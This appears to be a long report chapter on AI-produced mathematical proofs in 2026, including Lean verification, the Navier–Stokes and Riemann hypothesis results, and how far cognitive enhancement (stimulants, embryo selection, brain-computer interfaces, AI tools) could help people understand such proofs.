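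A result from 2016 shows how little a correct proof can explain. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. There are about 10<sup>2,355</sup> ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Their program reduced these to about a trillion cases, and its record of ruling them out took up 200 terabytes. They also produced a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the full proof, but reading it would not help anyone see why the limit is 7,825.

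### How Lean checks a proof

The AI results of 2026 used Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) traces Lean to a program he had written for debugging software and describes how mathematicians gradually adopted it.

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" specifies a program that takes two numbers with their halves and returns half of their sum. If the numbers are 2m and 2n, the program can return m + n, along with the rule of arithmetic that makes 2m + 2n equal to 2(m + n). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the rule applies, and it would reject the program if someone wrote m × n instead.

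Lean is itself software and has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that a complicated function is never zero, but mistakenly defines the function as always equal to 1. The kernel will accept a correct one-line proof, but the proof will not be about the intended function. At a Stanford symposium in the spring of 2026, de Moura said that people would still have to check that statements and definitions capture a paper's intended meaning, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

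Formal checking has sometimes improved understanding as well. In late 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to verify a theorem whose proof had driven him "almost crazy". He suspected nobody else had examined the proof in detail. By May 2021 a team under Johan Commelin had verified the part he was unsure about. Scholze said he had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and that Lean helped people find their way through it. The team also found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's ingredients. But the team members had to learn the argument because they wrote the code themselves, and nobody has to learn it if an AI writes the code.

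### From verified to teachable

At the same symposium, the mathematician and Fields medalist Terence Tao gave the name "proof digestion" to streamlining a proof, explaining it and connecting it with past and future research. His *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* describes a move from proof scarcity, when proofs were hard to find, to proof abundance. People can now generate proofs much faster than they can do the rest of mathematical work.

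Tao measures success by whether someone "can give a talk about it and take questions". Thurston similarly wrote in his 1994 essay, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, that what matters is whether mathematicians' work helps people to think more clearly about mathematics.

We can separate four stages that a proof may reach:

| Stage | What people have achieved | Evidence for it |
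|---|---|---|
| Verified | They have established that the result is correct | Independent checkers accept a proof of the right statement |
| Read | Someone has followed every step | That person can justify any line when asked |
| Digested | Experts have found the main ideas and discarded what the proof doesn't need | They can write a short outline from which other experts could rebuild the rest |
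| Teachable | Experts can pass the ideas on | A listener can ask questions and then use the ideas on a new problem |

As this report uses the term, understanding begins at the third stage. Someone who has only read a proof may be able to defend each line but not explain which lines matter or what would happen if an assumption changed.

Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work that other mathematicians had read and taught for years. Mathematicians formally verified it only in February 2026, with the help of an AI system. With AI, verification can come before understanding. Michael Freedman, another Fields medallist at the symposium, said that getting certified proofs of important results that nobody understands would be "kind of like space aliens landing".

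### Seven weeks with Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution.

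On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the equations can blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the solution using a model that was not publicly available. Metz's *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (2026) reports that the model took 88 hours and that OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof.

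Two weeks later, the result was verified but few people had learned anything from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans". He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, so he was criticising the exposition, not saying the ideas were beyond people.

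On 6 October, Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and a co-author argued that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it may prove the same theorem in a different way, and a successful check then does not show whether the original argument is correct.

Suppose a paper proves that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 by pairing numbers from opposite ends, but doesn't account for the middle number left over when n is odd. The accompanying code might prove the same formula by induction, showing that it holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Lean would accept the code and the theorem would be true, but the paper's argument would still have a gap, and anyone studying it would be reading a proof that nobody had verified.

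OpenAI's paper may still be correct, but the proof that a computer verified and the proof that people read could be different proofs of the same theorem. People who rely on the paper's ideas therefore have to check those ideas separately.

By 26 October, seven weeks after the announcement, the mathematician Scott Armstrong was reporting that several groups of experts largely grasped the idea. This is one person's assessment, and experts can grasp an idea without having a complete account of the details. But it differs greatly from the verdicts of late September, which people could easily have taken as evidence that they could not understand the proof.

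Specialists, however, already had many of the concepts they were likely to need to understand the proof. Mathematicians had expected that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem solved. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that only hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. A proof from a field with no such programme might take specialists much longer to understand.

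### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 721 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* reports that Lean had checked about 42% of the main results, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. No referees had examined the manuscripts, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day after an internal review. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt.

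The Lean share should also be treated with some caution. In November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London pointed out that nobody had yet run the strictest checks on many of these results, including the check that compares what the code proves with what it is supposed to prove.

If each manuscript took one group of experts seven weeks to understand, a single group would need 97 years for all 721, and a hundred groups would need about a year. Many are surely easier than Navier–Stokes, and some may not be worth the effort. But another release of the same size could come well before that year was over. People might then be able to understand any result they chose, while the share of results that anyone had understood kept falling.

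One result from the release, a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, turned out to be far easier to understand than it looked. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarized the argument in half a page. That summary is enough only for specialists who can supply the details, but it shows that people can come to understand an AI's proof, and that an AI's paper can be much longer than the idea behind it.

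### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes below a given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, while the true figure is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million must be below 550, and for larger numbers it grows only slightly faster than their square root.

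Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + … for some values of s and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have a real part of exactly one half.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the same claim for a wider family of functions. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper setting out the argument. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the library at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

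Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Within a day or so, other mathematicians had answers for this one:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one? Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described how people put the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Alpöge's code proves that existing statement, so neither he nor Claude had to write a new one.
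- Does the code compile? Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files without errors.
- Does it prove the theorem as stated? Two tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not quietly assume the hypothesis.
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

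The Lean and Mathlib communities declared on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof. In their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they added that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. For an error to go undetected, all the checkers would have to miss it.

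One checker took three minutes and fifteen seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each line and worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 24 years.

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof either. He wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the gaps in his knowledge included higher-rank automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions central to modern number theory. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one automorphic form into another, and he credited Claude with proposing to make the chain as long as the square root of a quantity X in the argument.

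So the person who had directed the research could not explain all of its result. He might have been able to learn the theory he was missing, since other people already know it. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people, if any, know all of that well, but specialists can divide it among themselves.

The form of the proof also limits how foreign its concepts can be. Lean does not accept undefined terms, so every new notion in the library has a definition that leads back to notions in Mathlib. Interpretability researchers have no such guarantee about the features of a neural network. People who read a Lean definition can know exactly what it defines, though they may not see why anyone would want that notion.

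### A proof that people could read

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof of the generalised hypothesis, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page proof without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

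People could read Masullo's draft and discuss its ideas but did not know whether it was correct, which was nearly the opposite of the situation with Alpöge's library. Tao also compared Alpöge's work with other results announced that day and ranked them by how digested they were. He put a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, as the most digested and the Lean-only Riemann proof as the least. Between them was a new Navier–Stokes result that was readable but incomplete. Understanding AI credits that result to Alpöge and Buckmaster and describes it as stronger than OpenAI's.

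### Shorter code and shorter explanations

Alpöge's note implied that a written version of the Riemann proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his description of the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and his view that much of it might prove unnecessary. The length of the code was therefore poor evidence of how difficult the mathematics was.

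Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions they had made with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and the other about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had finished checking the compact version by 26 November and found no errors.

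By these figures, the original is nearly 230 times as long as the compact version, though the true ratio is smaller if the count of 17 million includes comments and blank lines. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the compact version in about five weeks of full-time work. Most of the length that made the original hard to understand came from the way Alpöge and Claude wrote the code.

But a reader might not understand the proof any better after those five weeks. Lean has commands that search for a proof automatically, so one line can replace many steps. For example, a single command can prove that 97 is prime. A longer proof would explain why, by showing that 97 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 and that no larger primes need testing because 11 squared is greater than 97. A programmer can also shorten a proof by merging steps that a reader would rather see separately, or by removing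 the names that show what an intermediate result is for.

Sernau's two versions fit this pattern, because the one his team designed to be readable is about four times as long as the other. Short code, like low Kolmogorov complexity, guarantees that a short description exists but not that people can learn from it.

Rubinstein is still working on the written explanation. He drafted an account of the proof's ideas with help from three AI systems. His second version, dated 22 November, runs to 265 pages. Several intermediate results still lacked a proof that researchers could easily follow. He also has to avoid the mismatch that Hansen's team found in the Navier–Stokes case, since an AI helping to explain code could describe an argument that the code does not contain.

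Experts disagree about how long the finished account will be and when it will arrive. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected mathematicians to shorten it to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought extracting the ideas would take years.

A rough calculation supports the lower part of Saha's range. At 50 lines a page, 300,000 lines of code fill 6,000 pages. In 2000 the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared several formal proofs with their source texts and found that the formal proofs were about four times as long. At that ratio, the written version would be 1,500 pages. It might be much shorter, because the ratio varies a good deal and a paper can cite background results that the code has to prove.

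A proof of 1,500 pages would be long but not unprecedented. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians more than 10,000 journal pages. People can also produce a proof that no one person has read in full. They trust it because somebody understands each part, which nobody could yet claim for the Riemann proof.

Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that by early December the Clay Institute had moved the Riemann hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to its "active" ones. The institute's rules normally require publication in a recognised journal, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean certificate alone does not meet these conditions.

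### Who should do the digesting

In a guest post on Tao's blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari called the October release a turning point in the history of mathematics. But he complained that, despite some outstanding ideas, the papers were badly written and gave too little credit to earlier work, and that some were wrong. He wants journals to judge every paper as if an AI had helped to write it, and to give more weight to ideas and exposition. He also wants authors to have to explain why a result is interesting and how it fits into the field. When hiring, universities would pay less attention to lists of publications and more to conversation, breadth and a sense of where mathematics should go.

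Calegari thinks the fear that AI will hollow out whole areas of mathematics is exaggerated, and compares it to believing that the periodic table ended chemistry. But he also notes that after the classification of the finite simple groups, interest in the area declined even though rich questions remained. People may stop studying a subject once its main problem has an answer, whether or not they understand that answer.

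Tao is more worried. In a lecture on 9 October he called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to mathematics. He compares AI solutions to machines that lift weights for people at the gym, because mathematicians often learn most from the effort of solving a problem. The number theorist Andrew Granville similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) that his own understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty".

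If they are right, an AI could damage people's ability to understand its proofs, even when each proof is one that people can understand. The mathematicians who grasped the Navier–Stokes idea within weeks had spent years failing to solve the problem themselves. People who had never struggled with such problems might need far longer.

AI may also take over some of the work of making proofs understandable to people. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently unable to write exposition or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". Rubinstein's draft and Sernau's readable code are early examples of such work, though people directed both. But OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told the Stanford symposium that people may soon outsource thinking but cannot outsource understanding.

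These two views are compatible. An AI can produce a better explanation, as a good textbook does, and shorten the time people need to learn. They still have to learn from it, and somebody has to check whether they have. Tao's test is useful for this because audience questions soon expose a speaker who has only memorised an AI's summary.

Mathematicians also need a reason to do this work. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues that the profession rewards whoever proves a theorem first, although much of the hard work is making sense of existing results. If AI makes new theorems easy to produce, being first will matter less. Calegari's proposals would shift the reward towards explanation.

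### Proofs and the models that write them

Someone who understood every line of the Riemann proof would not thereby understand Claude, because people can judge a proof without knowing how the model produced it. Mathematicians can work out why a chain of length √X makes the argument succeed. To learn why Claude proposed that length, they would have to study its activations, or at least its written reasoning, and the answer might involve nothing that appears in the proof. Understanding this proof also would not help them predict what Claude will do with the next problem.

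This separation is convenient in mathematics, where people can accept a proof that passes the checks without trusting whoever wrote it. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to let an AI run a power station, because that decision depends on how the system will behave in the future.

Most subjects also have no equivalent of Lean. A formal check requires a precise statement of what people want, an agreed set of axioms and rules, and an argument that leaves nothing out. Programmers can sometimes meet these conditions, and de Moura originally developed Lean to verify software. But nobody can write down axioms from which to prove that a medicine is safe or that an economic policy will work. If an AI recommended a treatment for reasons doctors could not follow, they would have to run trials, which take years and can miss rare harms.

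Testing predictions can also mislead people for a long time. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model, with circular orbits around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's older earth-centred model. An astronomer who judged the two only by their predictions would have kept the wrong one. When predictions can mislead in this way, people may have to understand an AI's idea before they can tell whether it is right.

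## What cognitive enhancement could change, 2000–2026

*Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) in the journal *Nature*, imagines a world divided by cognitive enhancement. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now dominate research and share their findings through digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists have turned to interpreting metahuman work by deciphering translations of papers, taking devices apart, and monitoring laboratories from a distance. Experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old metahuman papers on the genetics of tissue matching. Critics in the story compare such work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could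 easily get European steel tools.

The therapy must be given before an embryo's brain cells begin to form, so nobody already alive can become a metahuman. The editorial still ends hopefully, because human researchers might find a way to upgrade adult minds step by step, which metahumans might never think of trying. It also notes that the people who invented the therapy were no smarter than the editorial's readers.

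Real enhancement methods are much weaker than Chiang's gene therapy. How much they could help people understand advanced AI depends on which human limits they raise and by how much.

### Memory, reading and speed

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. As *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts, later research found that the size of an item depends on expertise, because experts group more details together. Someone who can hold seven items and learns to group facts in threes can keep 21 facts in mind, which would otherwise require a working memory three times as large.

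The same paper estimates that a person can read 7,280 books by reading two a week from the age of 8 to 78. The British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000, about three times as many, so people already differ a good deal in how much they read without enhancement.

A third limit is the speed at which people make choices. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, which found that people process about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, moving and memorising. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A typist who produces ten characters a second works at about 10 bits per second, because the earlier letters make the next fairly easy to guess and each character therefore carries only about one bit. How hard the typist presses the keys doesn't count, because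 it doesn't change the text.

At that rate, a person would need more than 500 years, at 16 hours a day, to take in the seven billion 16-bit weights of a fairly small language model. At double the rate, it would still take more than 250 years. The comparison is rough, because the survey measured distinctions that change the outcome of a task, and the senses take in far more. But it suggests that people will always need a shorter description of a network than its list of weights.

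### Stimulants

Drugs are the easiest method to test. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of people who were not sleep-deprived. It measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 would lift an average person above about 84% of people who had taken a placebo.

Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, improved memory updating by 0.28 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 61st percentile on such tasks. Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) had an overall effect of 0.21 standard deviations, with larger effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with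 1,409 participants, and also found small but significant gains.

A single trial helps show what such numbers mean. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, gave 48 healthy young men a placebo on one day and one of three drugs on another. Those who took methylphenidate remembered an average of 20.7 of 72 words a day later, compared with 14.1 after the placebo. But their working memory did not improve. The longest string of digits they could repeat backwards averaged 7.1 with the drug and 7.3 after the placebo. Any improvement in their logical reasoning was too small to distinguish from chance. Caffeine sped up reactions in a test of attention, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test. With only 16 men per drug, the trial could easily have missed small effects.

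Some trials have found even smaller benefits. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug improved participants' sense of wellbeing but not their test scores, although many already scored close to the maximum on the attention test. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a much larger effect for methylphenidate, 1.4 standard deviations, but concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

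A student who remembers more of yesterday's reading will work through a long proof somewhat faster. But these drugs do little to increase the number of ideas a person can consider at once, which matters more when an argument is hard to break into parts.

### Selecting embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up thousands of small genetic effects into a polygenic score, and the couple can then implant the embryo with the highest score for some trait. For intelligence, the expected gain in IQ points over an embryo chosen at random is about

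i × 15 × √(r / 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score explains. The formula halves r because siblings differ genetically only about half as much as unrelated people. The number i is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above the average embryo. It is 1.54 for 10 embryos and 2.51 for 100.

| Share of differences the score explains | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 embryos |
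|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 33% | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 10% | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |

The first row matches the model in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of 10 embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used data from 2016 and 2017, put the upper bound for common genetic variants at about 9 points, close to the second row. The third row illustrates what a weaker score would achieve. Having ten times as many embryos raises the gain by only about 63%.

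Actual scores fall short of these models. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that they are much less useful for individuals than for populations, and work best for people similar to those in the original studies. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which examined scores for breast cancer, reports that they also work less well within families, a serious weakness here because the embryos are siblings. *Foretelling the Future* describes the practice as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling, with little on patient outcomes.

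Even the full 11.5 points would not produce a new kind of mind, since about 22% of people already score more than 11.5 points above the average. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic, though larger gains could build up over several generations. With one round of selection, two very able parents might have a child who grows up to understand more than almost anyone alive today, but that would still take an education and about twenty years.

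### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records brain activity through electrodes, and some devices also stimulate the brain. Jiang accepts that such devices help people whose injuries prevent them from moving or speaking, and that recent ones can decode attempted speech at high rates. But Jiang disputes the assumption that a thousand times as many electrodes would let a healthy person think and communicate nearly a thousand times as fast.

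Jiang expects strong diminishing returns because a very sensitive device would pick up words that the user was reading silently, imagining or deciding not to say. The user would have to select and confirm the right words before they counted as a message, which takes attention. Zheng and Meister joked that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels might eventually approach the speed of a phone call.

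Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their rhythms have stayed much the same, perhaps because the brain has to match the timing of muscles, which work similarly in all mammals. This evidence is indirect at best, because it does not measure how fast people can think. Jiang allows that people might have a faster stream of inner thought that does not show in their behaviour.

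To understand an AI, people would mainly need help taking in information. Stimulation might speed up learning by guiding changes in the brain's connections. Jiang argues that nobody could simply upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the player's own hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. This argument barely applies to theoretical knowledge such as a proof, which doesn't depend on anyone's hands. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write such knowledge into the brain, as Chiang's digital neural transfer would.

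### AI tools and the 250,000-page proof

The other way to enhance a mind is to give it better tools. AI tools can extend the mind as writing and mathematical models do, and the Riemann proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude shows how much this could matter.

Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, so the following is only an illustration. It compares a reader who manages 50 pages a day with one who reads ten times faster, and the original text with a version 200 times shorter.

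| | 250,000 pages | 1,250 pages |
|---|---|---|
| **50 pages a day** | About 14 years | 25 days |
| **500 pages a day** | About 16 months | 2.5 days |

No known drug or genetic selection makes anyone read ten times faster. Even at that speed, an enhanced reader would finish the long text more than a year after an ordinary reader finished the short one. Nobody masters new mathematics at 50 pages a day, but the ratios between reading times would be the same at one page a day.

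The 200-fold reduction is close to the actual one, since Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic shortened the code by slightly more than that within five days. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how hard this was to automate. Volunteers who deleted everything the final theorems did not use could remove only about 8% of the lines, and their version never compiled. Sernau and Claude expanded all the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for steps they could simplify or merge, and repackaged the result. They also replaced some parts with new arguments.

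Written explanations followed, including one of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155 by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports. At 50 pages a day, a person could read them in about 34 and 23 days, respectively. In Zagreb, a team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to write a readable account within days. He told srednja.hr, in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, that giving the argument a clearer logical structure mattered more than translating it out of code.

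Claude wrote all the code and documentation for Sernau's two shorter versions of the proof, and at the time no mathematician had read either version through. AI had also written much of the two long explanations, and Root.cz notes that neither had yet had a full independent human review. Superinteressante observes that shortening a proof requires understanding it. That is normally true when a person does the shortening, but a tool can give people a text short enough to read before anyone has understood the longer one.

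Some accounts are shorter partly because they leave out difficult parts. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his 265-page draft as a working guide. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a brief derivation but states that it does not establish one of the bounds it needs. Readers can learn the overall plan from such accounts and know which gaps they still have to fill.

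Whether an AI tool enhances someone's understanding also depends on how they use it. A mathematician who asks it to explain a step has learned something if they can then use the idea elsewhere, while someone who asks it for every answer gains only access to the answers.

### Which kinds of opacity enhancement reduces

Cognitive enhancement does little about opacity of access, because better memory does not give people access to a secret program or knowledge of what an activation represents. It also does little about opacity of prediction, because a few extra IQ points would not let anyone play as well as a superhuman chess program, which they would need to do to foresee all its moves.

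Enhancement is more relevant to the other two kinds:

| Method | Opacity of length | Opacity of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Slightly lower if people remember more of what they read | No evidence of a change |
| Embryo selection | Somewhat lower, but only for people not yet born | Lower only if greater capacity leads to new concepts |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Lower if a device speeds up learning | Unknown, because nobody has shown that a device could write in knowledge |
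| AI tools | Much lower when a tool finds a shorter explanation | Lower when a tool can teach people the concept |

Whether greater capacity leads to new concepts is disputed. It might, because people often form a concept by noticing how several ideas are related, and someone who can hold nine ideas in mind instead of seven can compare 36 pairs of them instead of 21.

The mathematician Jonathan Keating said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things people had already tried but had perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". If he is right, people with somewhat greater mental capacity might have found the proof themselves. They could also have taught it to others, since a combination of ideas is usually easier to learn than to discover.

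The opposing argument is that greater mental capacity would not necessarily give people new kinds of concepts. McGinn argued that larger frontal lobes would not help people who still formed their concepts in the same way. Embryo selection is especially open to this objection because it chooses among genetic variants that people already carry. It may produce more people like the best mathematicians of the past, but any conceptual limit shared by all human minds would have applied to those mathematicians too. Chiang's metahumans avoid this objection only because their brains differ from human brains before birth.

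Neither argument settles the matter, and neither does the Riemann proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell so far. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through possible chess moves. On that view, the main obstacle for people was the breadth of the search, which greater capacity or better tools would reduce. But Zador stresses that he is not a mathematician, and Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof was completely different from the earlier proof, which used familiar ideas. Mathematicians will be better able to judge once they have understood the whole proof.

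### The moving target

Even if enhancement works, AI may improve faster than people do. Developers release better systems within months, while an embryo selected for intelligence needs about two decades to become an adult who can study AI.

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis show how large the mismatch can be. In October 2026, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might make progress on it together by about 2050. Some forecasters had expected a proof by 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. An AI helped to produce the proof in November 2026, before a child from an embryo selected on the day Tao spoke could have been born. That child would be about 23 in 2050, just old enough to begin research.

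People can fall further behind AI even if enhancement helps them learn faster. Suppose that mastering the newest AI's results takes one year of study today, and that this rises by one year every year. After twenty years, an unenhanced person would need 21 years of study. A person whom enhancement had made twice as fast at learning would need 10.5 years, which is still more than ten times as long as today.

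The weakest assumption in the example is that results become steadily harder to understand as AI improves. Nobody has measured such a trend, and a better system might find simpler proofs. Alpöge had a strong intuition that his own proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", as he wrote in a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code was greatly simplified within five days.

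Which system people are trying to understand also matters. An existing proof does not change while people study it, and neither does an AI model if its developer keeps a copy of the weights. In Chiang's story, human scientists are about ten years behind on at least one subject, but they catch up with individual discoveries. A ten-year delay does little harm to someone studying a theorem, but it is a serious problem for a hospital that must decide this year whether to use a new diagnostic system, unless what doctors learned about older systems also applies to the new one.

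Unlike drugs and embryo selection, AI tools can improve as quickly as the systems they help people understand. If a newer model can produce an explanation of a result in half as many pages, readers need about half the time, with no change to their brains. But people still have to take in the explanation at human speed, and at some point a shorter text will leave out what they need to know or be so dense that they read it more slowly.

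Progress in AI might also slow, either because developers run into technical obstacles or because they agree to limit its pace. The Riemann forecasts are a reason not to count on technical obstacles, since Tao's forecast was off by more than twenty years only five weeks before the proof. An agreed slowdown would help some kinds of enhancement far more than others. It would have to last about twenty years for one generation of selected embryos to grow up. But a pause of a few weeks could help people with AI tools, who produced the first long explanations of the Riemann proof in less than two weeks.

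### When only a few people understand

If enhancement succeeded only for a small group, everyone else could still benefit from the group's discoveries, as patients benefit from medicines whose chemistry they have never studied. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes an argument that even a tiny improvement would be valuable if enough researchers had it. A drug that made each of the world's 10 million scientists 1% more productive would be hard to notice in any one of them, but its combined effect would equal the work of about 100,000 additional scientists.

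Enhancing experts would not directly improve other people's understanding. How much the experts could explain to them would depend on why they had failed to understand. If the material was too long, an expert could read it and write a shorter version. If the experts relied on concepts that other people could not form, their explanations might be as puzzling as the translated papers in Chiang's story, which baffled "even the most brilliant humans".

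People could still test what such experts told them by questioning several separately, comparing their answers, and asking for predictions that might turn out to be wrong. These tests work less well if the experts share the same interests or blind spots. Chiang observes in his editorial that metahumans' advantages tend to make them unaware of human concerns. Ordinary people may not be able to follow an enhanced expert's research, but they can tell the expert which problems need solving and object to solutions that cause harm.

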